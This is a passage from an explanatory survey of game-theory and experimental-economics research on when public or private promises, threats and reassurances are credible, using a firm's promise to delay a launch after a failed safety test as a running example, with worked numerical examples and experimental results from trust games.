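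In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately will always be honest with both together, because two non-negative payoffs cannot add up to a negative one. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three possible types of speaker, the speaker can sometimes convey information in private even when nothing he says in public is credible. The adding-up argument still holds for complete honesty, so in these cases the speaker presumably reveals only part of what he knows. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested such games in the laboratory. Players passed on more information in games where honest talk is theoretically possible than in games where it isn't, and adding a second audience changed what the sender communicated to the first.

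Private talk also lets a speaker tell different people different things, which is convenient for him but gives them a reason to doubt him. *Going Public* (2026) analyzes this trade-off for a principal who wants a group to approve a project and can message its members publicly or privately about a test. In equilibrium, she can achieve with public messages anything she can achieve with private ones. Public messaging is therefore at least as good for her, but this doesn't imply that the members learn more.

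How informative a press release from the firm with the delayed launch is depends on what the firm wants each reader to believe. Suppose it claims that it can easily afford to wait. A firm short of cash would like both the regulator and safety-minded customers to believe this, so adding the customers makes it no more honest. Lenders might be different. If they want their money back on schedule, a firm that expects to launch on time whatever the test shows would prefer them to know it, which gives it some reason not to promise a delay. On this reasoning, a promise to delay is more believable when it is addressed to people it might alarm.

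Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should conclude when a speaker chooses to tell her in private something he could have said in public. One of their examples suggests she should be cautious. A boss has two candidates for one promotion, and each will stay with the company if she thinks her chances are about even. If he truthfully told them which one he had chosen, the other would leave. He would rather leave both uncertain, so he might refuse to discuss the promotion in front of them together, where he could be believed, but make encouraging, empty remarks to each alone.

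### Threats that can work in private

A threat can succeed without being very credible if the other side can easily give way. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a dispute in which both the leader who makes a threat and the leader who receives it have audiences at home. Making the threat public makes it harder for the first leader to back down, but it also makes it harder for the second to concede, because their own voters will see them do it.

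Suppose that a threatened state would lose 10 from a war, 5 from conceding the disputed issue in private, and 9 from conceding it in public, because of the humiliation. If it resists, its expected loss is 10 times the probability that the threat is real. It will therefore concede to a private threat if it thinks this probability is above 50%, but to a public threat only if it thinks the probability is above 90%. It would concede to a private threat that it thinks is 60% likely to be real, or to a public one at 95%, but not to a public one at 85%. These numbers are invented, but Kurizaki's model shows that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. He illustrates this with the Alaska Boundary Dispute between the United States and Canada.

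Kurizaki's argument assumes that the threatened leader would suffer politically at home for conceding openly and that both sides can keep the exchange secret. Secrecy works in his model because the receiver needs less convincing. He doesn't claim that private threats are more informative.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, goes further and argues that private talk can change what the receiver believes even when the sender spends and risks nothing. In autumn 1876, Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Germany had not risked its standing with voters or spent money on troops. But from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria, and a Russian diplomat later wrote that his government had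 dropped the idea of attacking Austria because of Bismarck's warning.

Trager explains this by looking at how Russia might have responded. Most models of threats allow the receiver only to concede or stand firm, but in his it can also prepare for a conflict by finding new allies, building up its forces or striking first. Bismarck worried that even a mild threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, which would hurt Germany whether or not it carried out the threat. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken this risk.

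Suppose that a threat has a 60% chance of success and otherwise drives the receiver into a hostile alliance that leaves the threatener worse off by 5. A state that values the issue at 10 expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 from threatening. One that values it at 2 expects to lose 0.8, so it makes no threat. The receiver can learn from the threat because only the first kind of state makes it. The threat is equally informative in public and in private, provided that the receiver's preparations, such as the alliance, would hurt the threatener.

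The same risk can make a determined state keep quiet. If it expects its opponent to arm in response to a threat, it may prefer to catch the opponent unprepared. Trager shows that this silence can cause a war that a private warning would have prevented, since the opponent might have given way if it had known.

*How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013) describes another way free talk can be informative. A state that demands a lot may lose a compromise it could have had by asking for less. Suppose a moderate demand is sure to bring 4, while a large one has a 30% chance of bringing 10. A state that would not fight gets nothing if the large demand is refused, so it expects only 3 from that demand and makes the moderate one. A state that would fight if refused, and expects 5 from fighting, expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 from the large demand, so it makes that one. For this to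 work, the state that would not fight has to value the compromise, and the other side must be reasonably likely to reject the large demand.

Neither mechanism does much to make a firm's promise to delay a launch believable. The regulator may relax in response to the promise, which is what a dishonest firm wants. A private admission that the firm's last test went badly would be much easier to believe, because the regulator might respond by sending in inspectors.

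### Public commitments as bargaining leverage

When two sides bargain over something they can divide, a public commitment also changes how much each side can get. Tarar and Leventoğlu argue that this makes the commitment much less useful as a signal. Earlier models of audience costs assumed that a leader could only win or lose the whole disputed prize, but most territory can be split.

This invented example shows how the moderate commitment described earlier prevents a war. State S makes one final offer to state D. S thinks D is equally likely to be a high-resolve type, which would accept no less than 45% of the territory to avoid war, or a low-resolve type, which would accept 25%. War would leave S with the equivalent of 40%, so S would give up as much as 60% to avoid it.

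If S offers 25%, the low-resolve type accepts and the high-resolve type fights, so S expects 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 40 = 57.5%. If it offers 45%, both types accept and it keeps 55%. S therefore makes the smaller offer, which carries a 50% risk of war. Now suppose that both types of D publicly commit to getting at least 35%, with a severe penalty for accepting less. The smaller offer has to rise to 35%, which lowers S's expected share to 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 40 = 52.5%. S now prefers to offer 45%, and there is no war, though S has learned nothing about D.

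The high-resolve type might try to distinguish itself by committing to more, say 50%. S would still give up 50% rather than fight, so the low-resolve type would make the same commitment to get the same offer. The high-resolve type can avoid imitation only by demanding more than 60%, but S would rather fight than give up that much. The conclusion depends on the prize being divisible, and Tarar and Leventoğlu accept that the older results may hold when it isn't.

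Firms can use publicity this way too. A firm that has told its customers it will launch in June will lose more by postponing. If the regulator had planned to ask for three more months of testing, she may now settle for one. The two sides can compromise on the length of a delay, and the firm has improved its bargaining position without showing her whether it takes testing seriously.

### Secret reassurance and leaks

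Some promises are more credible in private because the promiser could not safely make them in public. Leaders sometimes secretly assure an enemy that they mean it no harm, even though their opponents at home would regard this as a betrayal. According to *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo 2013), such an assurance is believable because the enemy could embarrass the leader by revealing it. The paper's cases are Richard Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo Accord in 1993.

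The enemy here holds something like the blackmail material in Schelling's kidnapping story. The penalty for breaking the promise would come from an audience that has not yet heard it. This works only if there is significant opposition at home and the enemy can convince people that the secret conversation took place. A firm that privately promises a regulator to delay a launch would usually be happy for the public to find out, so the regulator gains no similar hold over it.

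In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue that a state's consistently friendly public statements are evidence of friendly intentions if hiding hostile ones is difficult enough. A government that talks peace while preparing to attack has to keep its officials from leaking the plan. It can restrict who talks to whom and monitor its staff, but doing so will make the plan less effective. Their example is Germany's reassurances during the July Crisis of 1914. The argument would apply to a firm whose plan to launch after a failed test would have to involve many engineers, but not to one where three executives could decide on their own.

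Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, study reassurances that are normally private but sometimes leak. In their model, two groups meet repeatedly, each sending a new member every time, and the two members simultaneously choose whether to keep the peace or attack. A "bad" group always attacks. Members of a "normal" group want to keep the peace if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same. All they know about the past is whether the other side seemed to attack last time, and that impression may be wrong.

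A normal member who remembers an attack can send a costly private reassurance. Members of bad groups sometimes send one too, just often enough to leave the receiver undecided. As in the breach-cost model, bluffing removes part of the signal's value. A costless message would be uninformative, because both kinds of sender want the receiver to keep the peace. Trager's private threats avoid this problem because they risk a hostile reaction. Moderately costly reassurance can prevent some conflicts between normal groups. It does not shorten those that start anyway, since they end only when someone mistakes an attack for peaceful conduct. If this happens 10% of the time, a conflict lasts ten rounds on average.

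A leak makes both the reassurance and its outcome public. If both sides then keep the peace, everyone can see that neither group is bad, and in one equilibrium they cooperate forever. But if the reassurance fails, later members may attack because they expect conflict. In that equilibrium, one public failure can keep two normal groups in permanent conflict. Both outcomes are possible however rare leaks are, and the model does not determine which will occur.

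Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better where institutions can get people to cooperate after one visible success, and that back-channels are usually safer where they cannot. Part of their case for back-channels is that leaked failures make later conflicts longer. Their argument for this is weak because it assumes that receivers sometimes respond peacefully to reassurances so easy to give that even a normal sender attacks after sending one. A receiver who understood the sender's incentives would attack every time.

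## Public words with hidden conduct, hidden revisions or hidden penalties

A firm may publicly promise to delay a launch if a safety test fails, but outsiders may not know how carefully it ran the test, whether it later rewrote its testing rules, or how much it would lose by breaking its word. In the breach-cost model, a lower chance of being caught only reduces the expected penalty. Hiding the firm's conduct, revisions or penalties can weaken the promise much more than that reduction would, though in some settings it has surprisingly little effect.

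### Hidden conduct

Models of commitment usually assume that one side moves first and the other sees exactly what it did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through a version with two choices for each side. It gives only the payoffs, but they fit a story about two rival companies deciding how large a plant to build. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

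| | Follower builds small | Follower builds large |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader builds small | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more from a small plant than from a large one, whatever the follower does. If the two choose at the same time, the leader therefore builds small, the follower builds large, and each gets 4. But if the leader builds first in full view, it should build large, because the follower will see the large plant and build small, which gives the leader 5.

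Now suppose the follower relies on a report that is right 99% of the time. If the follower were certain that the leader would build large, it would treat any report of a small plant as an error and build small anyway. The leader could then secretly build small and earn 6, so the follower can't be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomizes, the leader builds small, the follower builds large whatever the report says, and the leader gets 4, losing the whole benefit of commitment.

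Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out randomization. If players can randomize, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, as long as the noise is small. In such an equilibrium of Turocy's example, the leader builds a large plant 99% of the time. A report of a small plant is then as likely to be wrong as right, and the follower responds to it by building small about 49% of the time. After a report of a large plant, the follower always builds small. The leader earns about 4.99 on average, almost the full 5. Turocy finds an equilibrium of this kind whenever the report is right at least 75% of the time. In a third equilibrium, the leader builds large only 1% of the time.

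In the good equilibrium, the follower takes the report seriously only because the leader occasionally cheats. Similarly, a regulator who was certain that a firm would test properly would dismiss a bad report as a mistake, and a firm that knew this would have less reason to test properly.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find that with more than two players, too, a small amount of noise usually leaves at least one outcome of the noise-free game approximately intact. But theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had people play three versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts, and the experiment gave some support to the equilibrium that van Damme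 and Hurkens emphasize. In practice, a little noise probably weakens commitment less than Bagwell's result suggests.

Observation may also be accurate but costly. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games a small cost of observing the leader has the same effect on payoffs as making the leader's action unobservable. The problem is much the same as with noise, since a follower who is sure what it would find won't pay to look. By contrast, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that in contests where the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy, an equilibrium with randomization fully preserves the value of commitment. A regulator might avoid the problem by inspecting on a fixed schedule, so that she looks even when she expects to find nothing wrong.

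### Climate pledges and noisy shaming

Noise can also change what people promise in the first place. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own climate targets and later review each other's progress, with no formal penalty for failure. Melnick and Smith (2024), in *Shaming Paris*, model a country where one party sets a pledge, an election follows, and the winner decides how much effort to make. Other countries see only a noisy measure of that effort. If the measure falls short of the pledge, they shame the government, which costs it σ. For a pledge y and effort a, the winner's payoff, leaving out other countries' efforts, is:

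a − λa²/2 − σ × P(measured effort is below y)

The parameter λ measures how burdensome the party finds effort. On its own, a party would choose an effort of 1/λ. If measurement is perfect, it will meet any pledge up to (1 + √(2λσ))/λ. If it pledges more than that, it will exert only 1/λ and accept the shaming.

Melnick and Smith graph effort for a Green party with λ = 1 and a Brown party with λ = 2, with σ = 1 and a measurement error whose standard deviation is 0.5. With perfect measurement, Green would meet pledges up to 2.41 and Brown up to 1.5. Solving the model for four pledges gives these efforts.

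| Pledge | Green, perfect measurement | Green, noisy measurement | Brown, perfect measurement | Brown, noisy measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Noise makes Green work harder when the pledge is modest, because Green wants a safety margin. With a pledge of 1, it makes an effort of 1.49 and still has a 16% chance of being shamed. With a pledge of 2, avoiding shame reliably would take more effort than Green thinks worthwhile, so it makes an effort of only 1.30 and has a 92% chance of being shamed. With this much noise, no pledge can raise Green's effort above 1.80 or Brown's above 0.90.

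Noise also makes ambitious pledges less attractive. When measurement is perfect and the parties care only about climate policy, Green pledges 1, its preferred effort, which forces Brown to make the same effort if Brown wins. But with the noise above and even odds of winning, Green expects a payoff of about 0.36 from pledging 1 and 0.46 from pledging nothing. Melnick and Smith derive the best pledges only for perfect measurement, but they too find that policy-minded parties prefer low pledges in their noisy example.

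Parties that mainly want to win office behave differently. Suppose measurement is perfect again and the typical voter's λ is 1.5, halfway between the parties. Brown then pledges 2.41, which it does not intend to deliver. If elected, Green would deliver it at a cost the voter dislikes, so the pledge helps Brown win. If Green sets the pledge instead, it chooses 1 and keeps it. The bolder pledge comes from the party that would break it. Voters in the model know each party's costs and aren't fooled, but an outsider who judged sincerity by ambition would wrongly think Brown was the more sincere party.

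A firm has no close equivalent of Brown's electoral motive, but its tests may well be noisy. If a safe product often fails a demanding test by chance, the firm may put less work into passing than it would if the pass mark were lower.

### Hidden revisions

A firm may keep its promise to report its test results but change how it reports them. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) describes an experiment on this problem, in which a computer draws a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, while the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red, even if the ball is blue.

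Before the draw, the sender publicly commits to a reporting rule, which sets how often she will send each message for each colour of ball. She then sees the ball and can privately choose a different rule. The receiver sees the original rule and one message, but he doesn't know which rule produced the message. He does know the chance that it came from the revision, which is 80%, 20% or zero, depending on the group.

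In some groups the information was unverifiable, and the sender could say "red" or "blue" whatever the ball's colour. In others it was verifiable, so she could only report the true colour or send an empty message. The theory predicts that private revision should have opposite effects in the two cases.

When the sender can lie but can't revise, her best rule is to say "red" for every red ball and for half the blue ones. "Red" is then true half the time, which is just enough for a rational receiver to guess red. If she can revise after seeing a blue ball, she will always want to say "red". An 80% chance of revision should therefore make her messages worthless. A 20% chance should do no harm, because she can offset it with a stricter public rule, saying "red" for only three in eight blue balls. Counting revisions, she still says "red" for half the blue balls (0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 = 0.5).

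When the sender can't lie, a chance to revise should make her more informative. A sender with a red ball will want to show it, so the receiver can infer from an empty message that the ball is blue. Without the chance to revise, the sender does better by committing to send an empty message for every red ball and half the blue ones, so that the receiver has an even chance of being right if he guesses red when the message is empty.

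Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 New York University undergraduates, who each played 25 rounds with changing partners. The table gives the results for the last ten rounds. Informativeness is the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses that a perfectly rational receiver would make from the sender's messages. It is 0 when the messages reveal nothing useful and 1 when they reveal the colour.

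| Chance of private revision | 80% | 20% | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable information, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable information, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable information, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable information, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The effects were in the predicted directions. With unverifiable information, a high chance of revision made the messages completely uninformative, while a low chance had almost no effect. With verifiable information, messages were most informative when revision was most likely.

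The public rules showed little sign of this. Where senders could lie, their public rules had an informativeness of 0.48 on their own when the chance of revision was 80%, and 0.43 when it was 20%. The revised rules scored 0.00 and 0.02. An outsider who read only the public rules would have thought the two groups about equally honest, though the messages that receivers got in the 80% group were worthless. The same could be true of two AI developers with similar published safety frameworks, if one is much freer to revise its framework in private.

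The receivers took the chance of revision into account. When revision was impossible, they were more willing to believe "red" if the public rule was more honest. When the chance of revision was 80%, the public rule hardly affected how they responded. But they had been told the chance. A regulator who doesn't know how often a firm rewrites its rules may trust those rules too much or too little.

The theory predicted the size of the effects less accurately. When senders couldn't revise at all, verifiable and unverifiable messages should have been equally informative, but the scores were 0.77 and 0.34. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders chose their public rule as if nothing bound them to it, so they told the truth only when they had to. Receivers' mistakes can't directly explain the gap, because the measure assumes a perfectly rational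 receiver.

This gives the firm with the safety test a good reason to care about the form of its reports. Its promise to write an honest summary could be worthless if it can rewrite the summary after a failed test. The firm's freedom to change its mind does much less harm if it can only hand over authentic results or stay silent, because the regulator can then treat silence as a bad sign. But she can do this only if she knows that the firm has a result to show.

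### Hidden penalties

A firm that would suffer badly for breaking a promise would like the regulator to know that. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies the case where only the promiser knows how much it would suffer for a breach. Under certain assumptions, every promiser gets the same terms as the least trustworthy one.

Li's main example is a loan. A borrower offers an interest rate r, and an investor chooses an amount i to lend. The borrower's project turns i into 2i, and she then owes i + ri. If she refuses to pay, a court takes her endowment, θ, and gives it to the investor. She therefore repays only if the debt is no larger than θ, so θ serves as the breach cost.

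Lending i costs the investor i + i²/2. If he expects repayment, he gains ri − i²/2, which is largest when i = r. The borrower is left with 2i − (i + ri), or i − ri. Putting i = r into both sides gives:

condition for repayment: r(1 + r) ≤ θ

borrower's payoff: r − r²

Her payoff rises with r until r reaches 0.5, because a higher rate attracts a larger loan. She should offer the highest rate, up to 0.5, at which the investor can trust her to repay.

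| Borrower's endowment | Best rate if the investor knows the endowment | Amount owed | Payoff if known | Payoff if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

When endowments are hidden, the poorer borrower can copy the richer one's offer of 0.5. If the investor believes her and lends 0.5, she will default on a debt of 0.75, lose only 0.24, and end up with 2 × 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.76. So the investor can't treat an offer of 0.5 as proof of wealth. In the outcome Li selects, both borrowers offer 0.2, the rate at which even the poorer one would repay. The richer borrower's extra endowment earns her nothing, and the investor gains 0.02 from her instead of the 0.125 he could have gained.

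Every borrower keeps her promise in this outcome, but the richer borrower promises less than she could have repaid. The investor could not tell from a perfect repayment record which borrowers could support a larger loan.

#### Why the better outcome unravels

If nine in ten borrowers have the larger endowment, another possible outcome is that all borrowers offer 0.5. The investor knows that one in ten will default, so he lends only 0.35. The richer borrowers repay and earn 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, while the poorer ones default and earn 2 × 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.46. The investor expects to gain about 0.085. Everyone does better than when all borrowers offer 0.2.

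This can be an equilibrium if the investor assumes that anyone who offers a different rate is poor. Li rules it out with the Intuitive Criterion, a rule from the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps for interpreting unexpected behaviour. If one type would lose by making a surprising offer whatever the investor concluded from it, and another type could gain, the investor should rule out the first type.

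If a borrower unexpectedly offered a rate of 0.34, the investor would lend her at most 0.34, even if he were sure of repayment. A poorer borrower would then get at most 2 × 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.44, which is less than the 0.46 she already gets, so she has no reason to make the offer. A richer borrower would get 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.22, if the investor believed her, which is more than her current 0.175. The investor should therefore conclude that the borrower is rich and lend her 0.34. Richer borrowers know this, so they abandon the offer of 0.5.

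Borrowers can't settle on 0.34 either. If only richer borrowers offered it, the investor would recognize poorer borrowers by their other offers, and the poorer ones could get no more than 0.16. They would then copy the 0.34 offer to get 0.44. The offer of 0.2 is stable because both types earn 0.16 from it and a poorer borrower has at least as much to gain as a richer one from any other offer, so the investor can always reasonably suspect that an unusual offer comes from a poorer borrower.

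Li's conclusion depends heavily on this reasoning. Without the Intuitive Criterion, there is a range of equilibria, some of them better for everyone. Each step of the argument is sensible, but an investor who had seen most borrowers repay at 0.5 might never reason this way.

The model also covers a single transaction. Li notes that earlier research on repeated dealings found the opposite, that a promiser's private information does affect the terms of the agreement. In those models, people keep promises partly because they want the relationship to continue. Li suggests that the results differ either because the dealings are repeated or because the earlier papers select equilibria that are good for the parties. For a regulator who deals with the same few firms every year, the earlier models may fit better than Li's.

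The loan example is also special because the investor receives whatever the borrower loses by defaulting. A firm that breaks a safety promise may pay a fine or lose customers without compensating anyone it has harmed. Li extends the result to cases like this, using the example of a government agency that pays a penalty if it cheats a supplier. The extension covers only equilibria in which the supplier doesn't randomize, and in these every agency gets the terms that suit the one facing the mildest penalty. In another extension, the listener can refuse to deal, and trade can stop completely if those terms are worse for the promiser than no agreement.

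#### What disclosure can do

Li finds that publicly disclosing information about hidden penalties before the offer helps only if the disclosure sometimes rules out the weakest type. Suppose an auditor announces that a borrower's endowment is 0.75 with 99% probability and 0.24 with 1% probability. Under the Intuitive Criterion, she still gets the terms for an endowment of 0.24. If the auditor instead certifies that her endowment is at least 0.39, she can offer a rate of 0.3 and earn 0.21, even if the auditor doesn't say how much more she has.

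This is a reason to sort borrowers into bands, as credit-rating agencies do. Suppose a borrower is equally likely to have an endowment of 0.24, 0.39 or 0.75. With no rating, every borrower earns 0.16.

| Rating system | Payoff at 0.24 | Payoff at 0.39 | Payoff at 0.75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Two grades, with 0.75 in the top one | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.190 |
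| Two grades, with 0.39 and 0.75 in the top one | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.193 |
| Three grades | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.207 |

Three grades are best if running them costs nothing, but two may be better if each extra grade is expensive. With two grades, each borrower gets the terms that suit the poorest borrower in her grade.

A firm that promises to delay a launch if a test fails could apply this by depositing a fixed sum with a third party, which it would forfeit if it launched anyway. The regulator wouldn't need to know what else the firm stood to lose, because she would know it would lose at least the deposit. A law that set a minimum fine for every firm would raise the minimum loss in the same way. But in Li's model, evidence that most firms have a lot to lose wouldn't help as long as the regulator couldn't rule out that this firm had very little to lose.

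## Trust games: do people keep promises better when they can be seen?

In the breach-cost model, a firm may keep even a private promise because it has an aversion to lying, m. If the promise is public, the firm also risks being caught and penalized for breaking it. Economists have tried to measure both motives in laboratory games where strangers make promises to each other about small sums of money.

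Many of these experiments use a trust game with hidden action from *Promises and Partnership*, a 2006 paper by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg. One player, the truster, can stay out or come in. If she comes in, the other player, the trustee, can keep all the money or cooperate. If the trustee cooperates, a die decides what the truster gets.

| What the players do | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
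|---|---|---|
| Truster stays out | $5 | $5 |
| Truster comes in, trustee keeps the money | $0 | $14 |
| Truster comes in, trustee cooperates | $12 with a five-in-six chance, otherwise $0 | $10 |

The truster earns $10 on average if the trustee cooperates, so she should come in if she thinks the chance of cooperation is above half. A purely selfish trustee would always take the $14. Because of the die, a truster who ends up with nothing can't tell whether he took the $14 or she was unlucky.

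Charness and Dufwenberg let some trustees write the truster a message first. If everyone were selfish, these messages would be uninformative, since every trustee wants the truster to come in. But *Exploring Image Motivation in Promise Keeping* (Grubiak, 2019) reports that the truster came in and the trustee cooperated in 50% of pairs with messages, compared with 20% of pairs without them. *Promises and Image Concerns* (Schütte and Thoma, 2014) reports that the share of trusters who came in was 74% with messages and 56% without, and the share of trustees who cooperated was 67% with messages and 44% without. Of the trustees who could write, 57% promised to cooperate, and three-quarters of those kept their promise.

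### Guilt, or a preference for keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people keep promises to avoid guilt. A promise raises the truster's expectations, and the trustee would feel guilty about disappointing them. Alternatively, people may dislike breaking their word regardless of what anyone expects of them. If guilt is the main reason, a promise that nobody believes should have little effect on what the promiser does.

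Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separated the two explanations by switching some players' partners after promises had been made. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds, with a new partner each time. Partners exchanged messages, and the computer then gave one of them the trustee's choice, with the same payoffs in euros. The other, the recipient, made no decision. In half of the pairs, the computer then replaced the recipient with one from another pair. The deciding player learned of the switch and could read what the new recipient had been promised, but the recipients didn't know about it. A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations with or without a switch, and the deciding player knew this.

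Players who had promised to cooperate did so 73% of the time with the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time with a new recipient who had received the same kind of promise from someone else. Yet they thought the two recipients expected almost the same from them (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). The cooperation rate was about the same, 52%, for new recipients who had received no promise. Chatting alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because players who had chatted without promising cooperated about as often with their own partner (52%) as with other people's partners (about 55%).

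Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own promises. Later experiments suggest that guilt matters too. In Grubiak's account, Ederer and Stremitzer used an unreliable random device to vary what people expected and found evidence of guilt. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues varied both promises and expectations. Participants kept promises about equally often whether expectations were high or low, but higher expectations separately raised cooperation. Both motives would be part of m in the breach-cost model, and neither depends on an audience being able to check what happened.

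### Promises that never arrive

Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, tested what happens when a promise stays hidden. They ran Charness and Dufwenberg's game in euros with 216 participants in Tilburg. Each trustee wrote a message on paper, knowing that it had a 50% chance of reaching the truster. After a public draw, both players knew whether the message would arrive, and the trustee then made his choice.

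| Trustees who cooperated | Had promised | Had not promised |
|---|---|---|
| Message delivered | 59% (20 of 34) | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Message not delivered | 39% (14 of 36) | 11% (2 of 18) |

Trustees who wrote a promise that was never delivered still cooperated more than those who wrote none, even though an undelivered promise can't raise anyone's expectations. Ismayilov and Potters first took this as evidence that making a promise binds people. They then ran a control treatment in which trustees could send messages but not promises. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports that average cooperation was no lower in this treatment. Ismayilov and Potters therefore dropped their first interpretation and concluded that cooperative people are simply more likely to promise.

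This is still a problem for the theory of cheap talk, because selfish trustees also had good reason to promise. Trusters came in 76% of the time after a promise and 55% of the time after any other message. Ismayilov and Potters argued in the first paper that even pure selection requires some people to dislike breaking a promise nobody has received. The rates for trustees who made no promise suggest that some of them would cooperate if their message arrived but not if it was lost. A promise could only help such a trustee if it arrived, and so his decision not to make one suggests that he would have minded breaking it if it was lost.

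Delivering the trustee's message to the other player raised cooperation by 20 percentage points among trustees who had promised and by 34 points among those who had not. The experiment therefore gives no sign that a promise in particular binds people more once somebody has read it. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that passing a sheet of paper from one player to the other makes the two feel less like strangers.

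### Showing the truster what the trustee did

Schütte and Thoma kept the promise visible and varied whether the truster learned what the trustee had done. Their 406 participants in Munich played a version of the game in which a trustee gained 10 tokens, or €2.50, by keeping the money. Most trustees could first choose from a short menu of messages, including "I promise to choose Roll", where "Roll" meant cooperating. After the trustee sent his message but before he acted, the computer told him whether the truster would see his choice. The trusters didn't know this varied, so their expectations couldn't differ between the two conditions.

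| Trustees who could send a message | Choice hidden | Choice revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 51% (37 of 72) | 68% (48 of 71) |
| Kept the promise | 81% (30 of 37) | 85% (41 of 48) |
| Cooperated, all trustees | 51% | 63% |

More trustees cooperated when the truster would see their choice than when it stayed hidden, but more of them had also promised. The difference in promising must have been chance, because the two groups had identical instructions when they chose their messages. If the hidden group had sent the same mix of messages as the revealed group, and cooperated at its own actual rate after each type of message, about 61% would have cooperated, almost the same as the 63% in the revealed group. The small difference in how often the groups kept their promises was not significant (p = 0.27).

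Revealing the trustee's choice may have added little because the hidden condition didn't conceal it well. Of the 37 trustees who made promises in that condition, 30 cooperated and seven kept the money. About five of the 30 would be expected to lose the die roll, so if every truster had opted in, about 12 would have received nothing, seven of them because of a broken promise. A trustee who broke his promise could therefore expect the truster to suspect it.

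In 60 pairs without messages, 37% of trustees cooperated when the truster would see their choice and 53% when she wouldn't. Schütte and Thoma suggest that some trustees resented the sudden announcement. They found no sign that trustees worried about looking selfish.

### "I promise" and "I will"

In one version of the experiment, trustees could also write "I will choose Roll", without the word "promise". Only 5 of the 19 who did so cooperated, compared with 26 of the 34 who promised. Trusters, who hadn't seen the menu, came in about as often after "I will" (74%) as after a promise (79%). After "I will", coming in was worth about 5 tokens on average, compared with 10 for staying out. Of the trustees who cooperated, 15% had sent "I will", compared with 38% of those who kept the money. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.4, which makes "I will" evidence that the trustee would keep the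 money, although the figure is rough because only 19 trustees sent that message.

Perhaps the trustees who wrote "I will" told themselves that they hadn't promised anything. A regulator reading a safety document might want to notice where the firm writes "we will" instead of "we commit to", particularly if it uses the stronger phrase elsewhere.

The menu also affected how informative the promises were. In a follow-up to their first experiment, published in 2010, Charness and Dufwenberg let trustees send either a ready-made promise or a blank sheet, and the trusters knew these were the options. The table compares this with the other experiments, using the figures that Schütte and Thoma report for both of Charness and Dufwenberg's studies. To calculate the likelihood ratios, it divides the share of cooperating trustees who had promised by the share of the others who had. (Some trustees who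 didn't promise might have behaved differently if they had, so the ratios are approximate.)

| Experiment | Promised | Kept the promise | Cooperated, all trustees | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg, free messages | 57% | 75% | 67% | 1.5 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, promise or blank sheet | 85% | 61% | 58% | 1.1 |
| Vanberg, partner not switched | 80% | 73% | 69% | 1.2 |
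| Ismayilov and Potters, message delivered | 63% | 59% | 54% | 1.2 |
| Schütte and Thoma, both menus | 59% | 84% | 57% | 3.8 |

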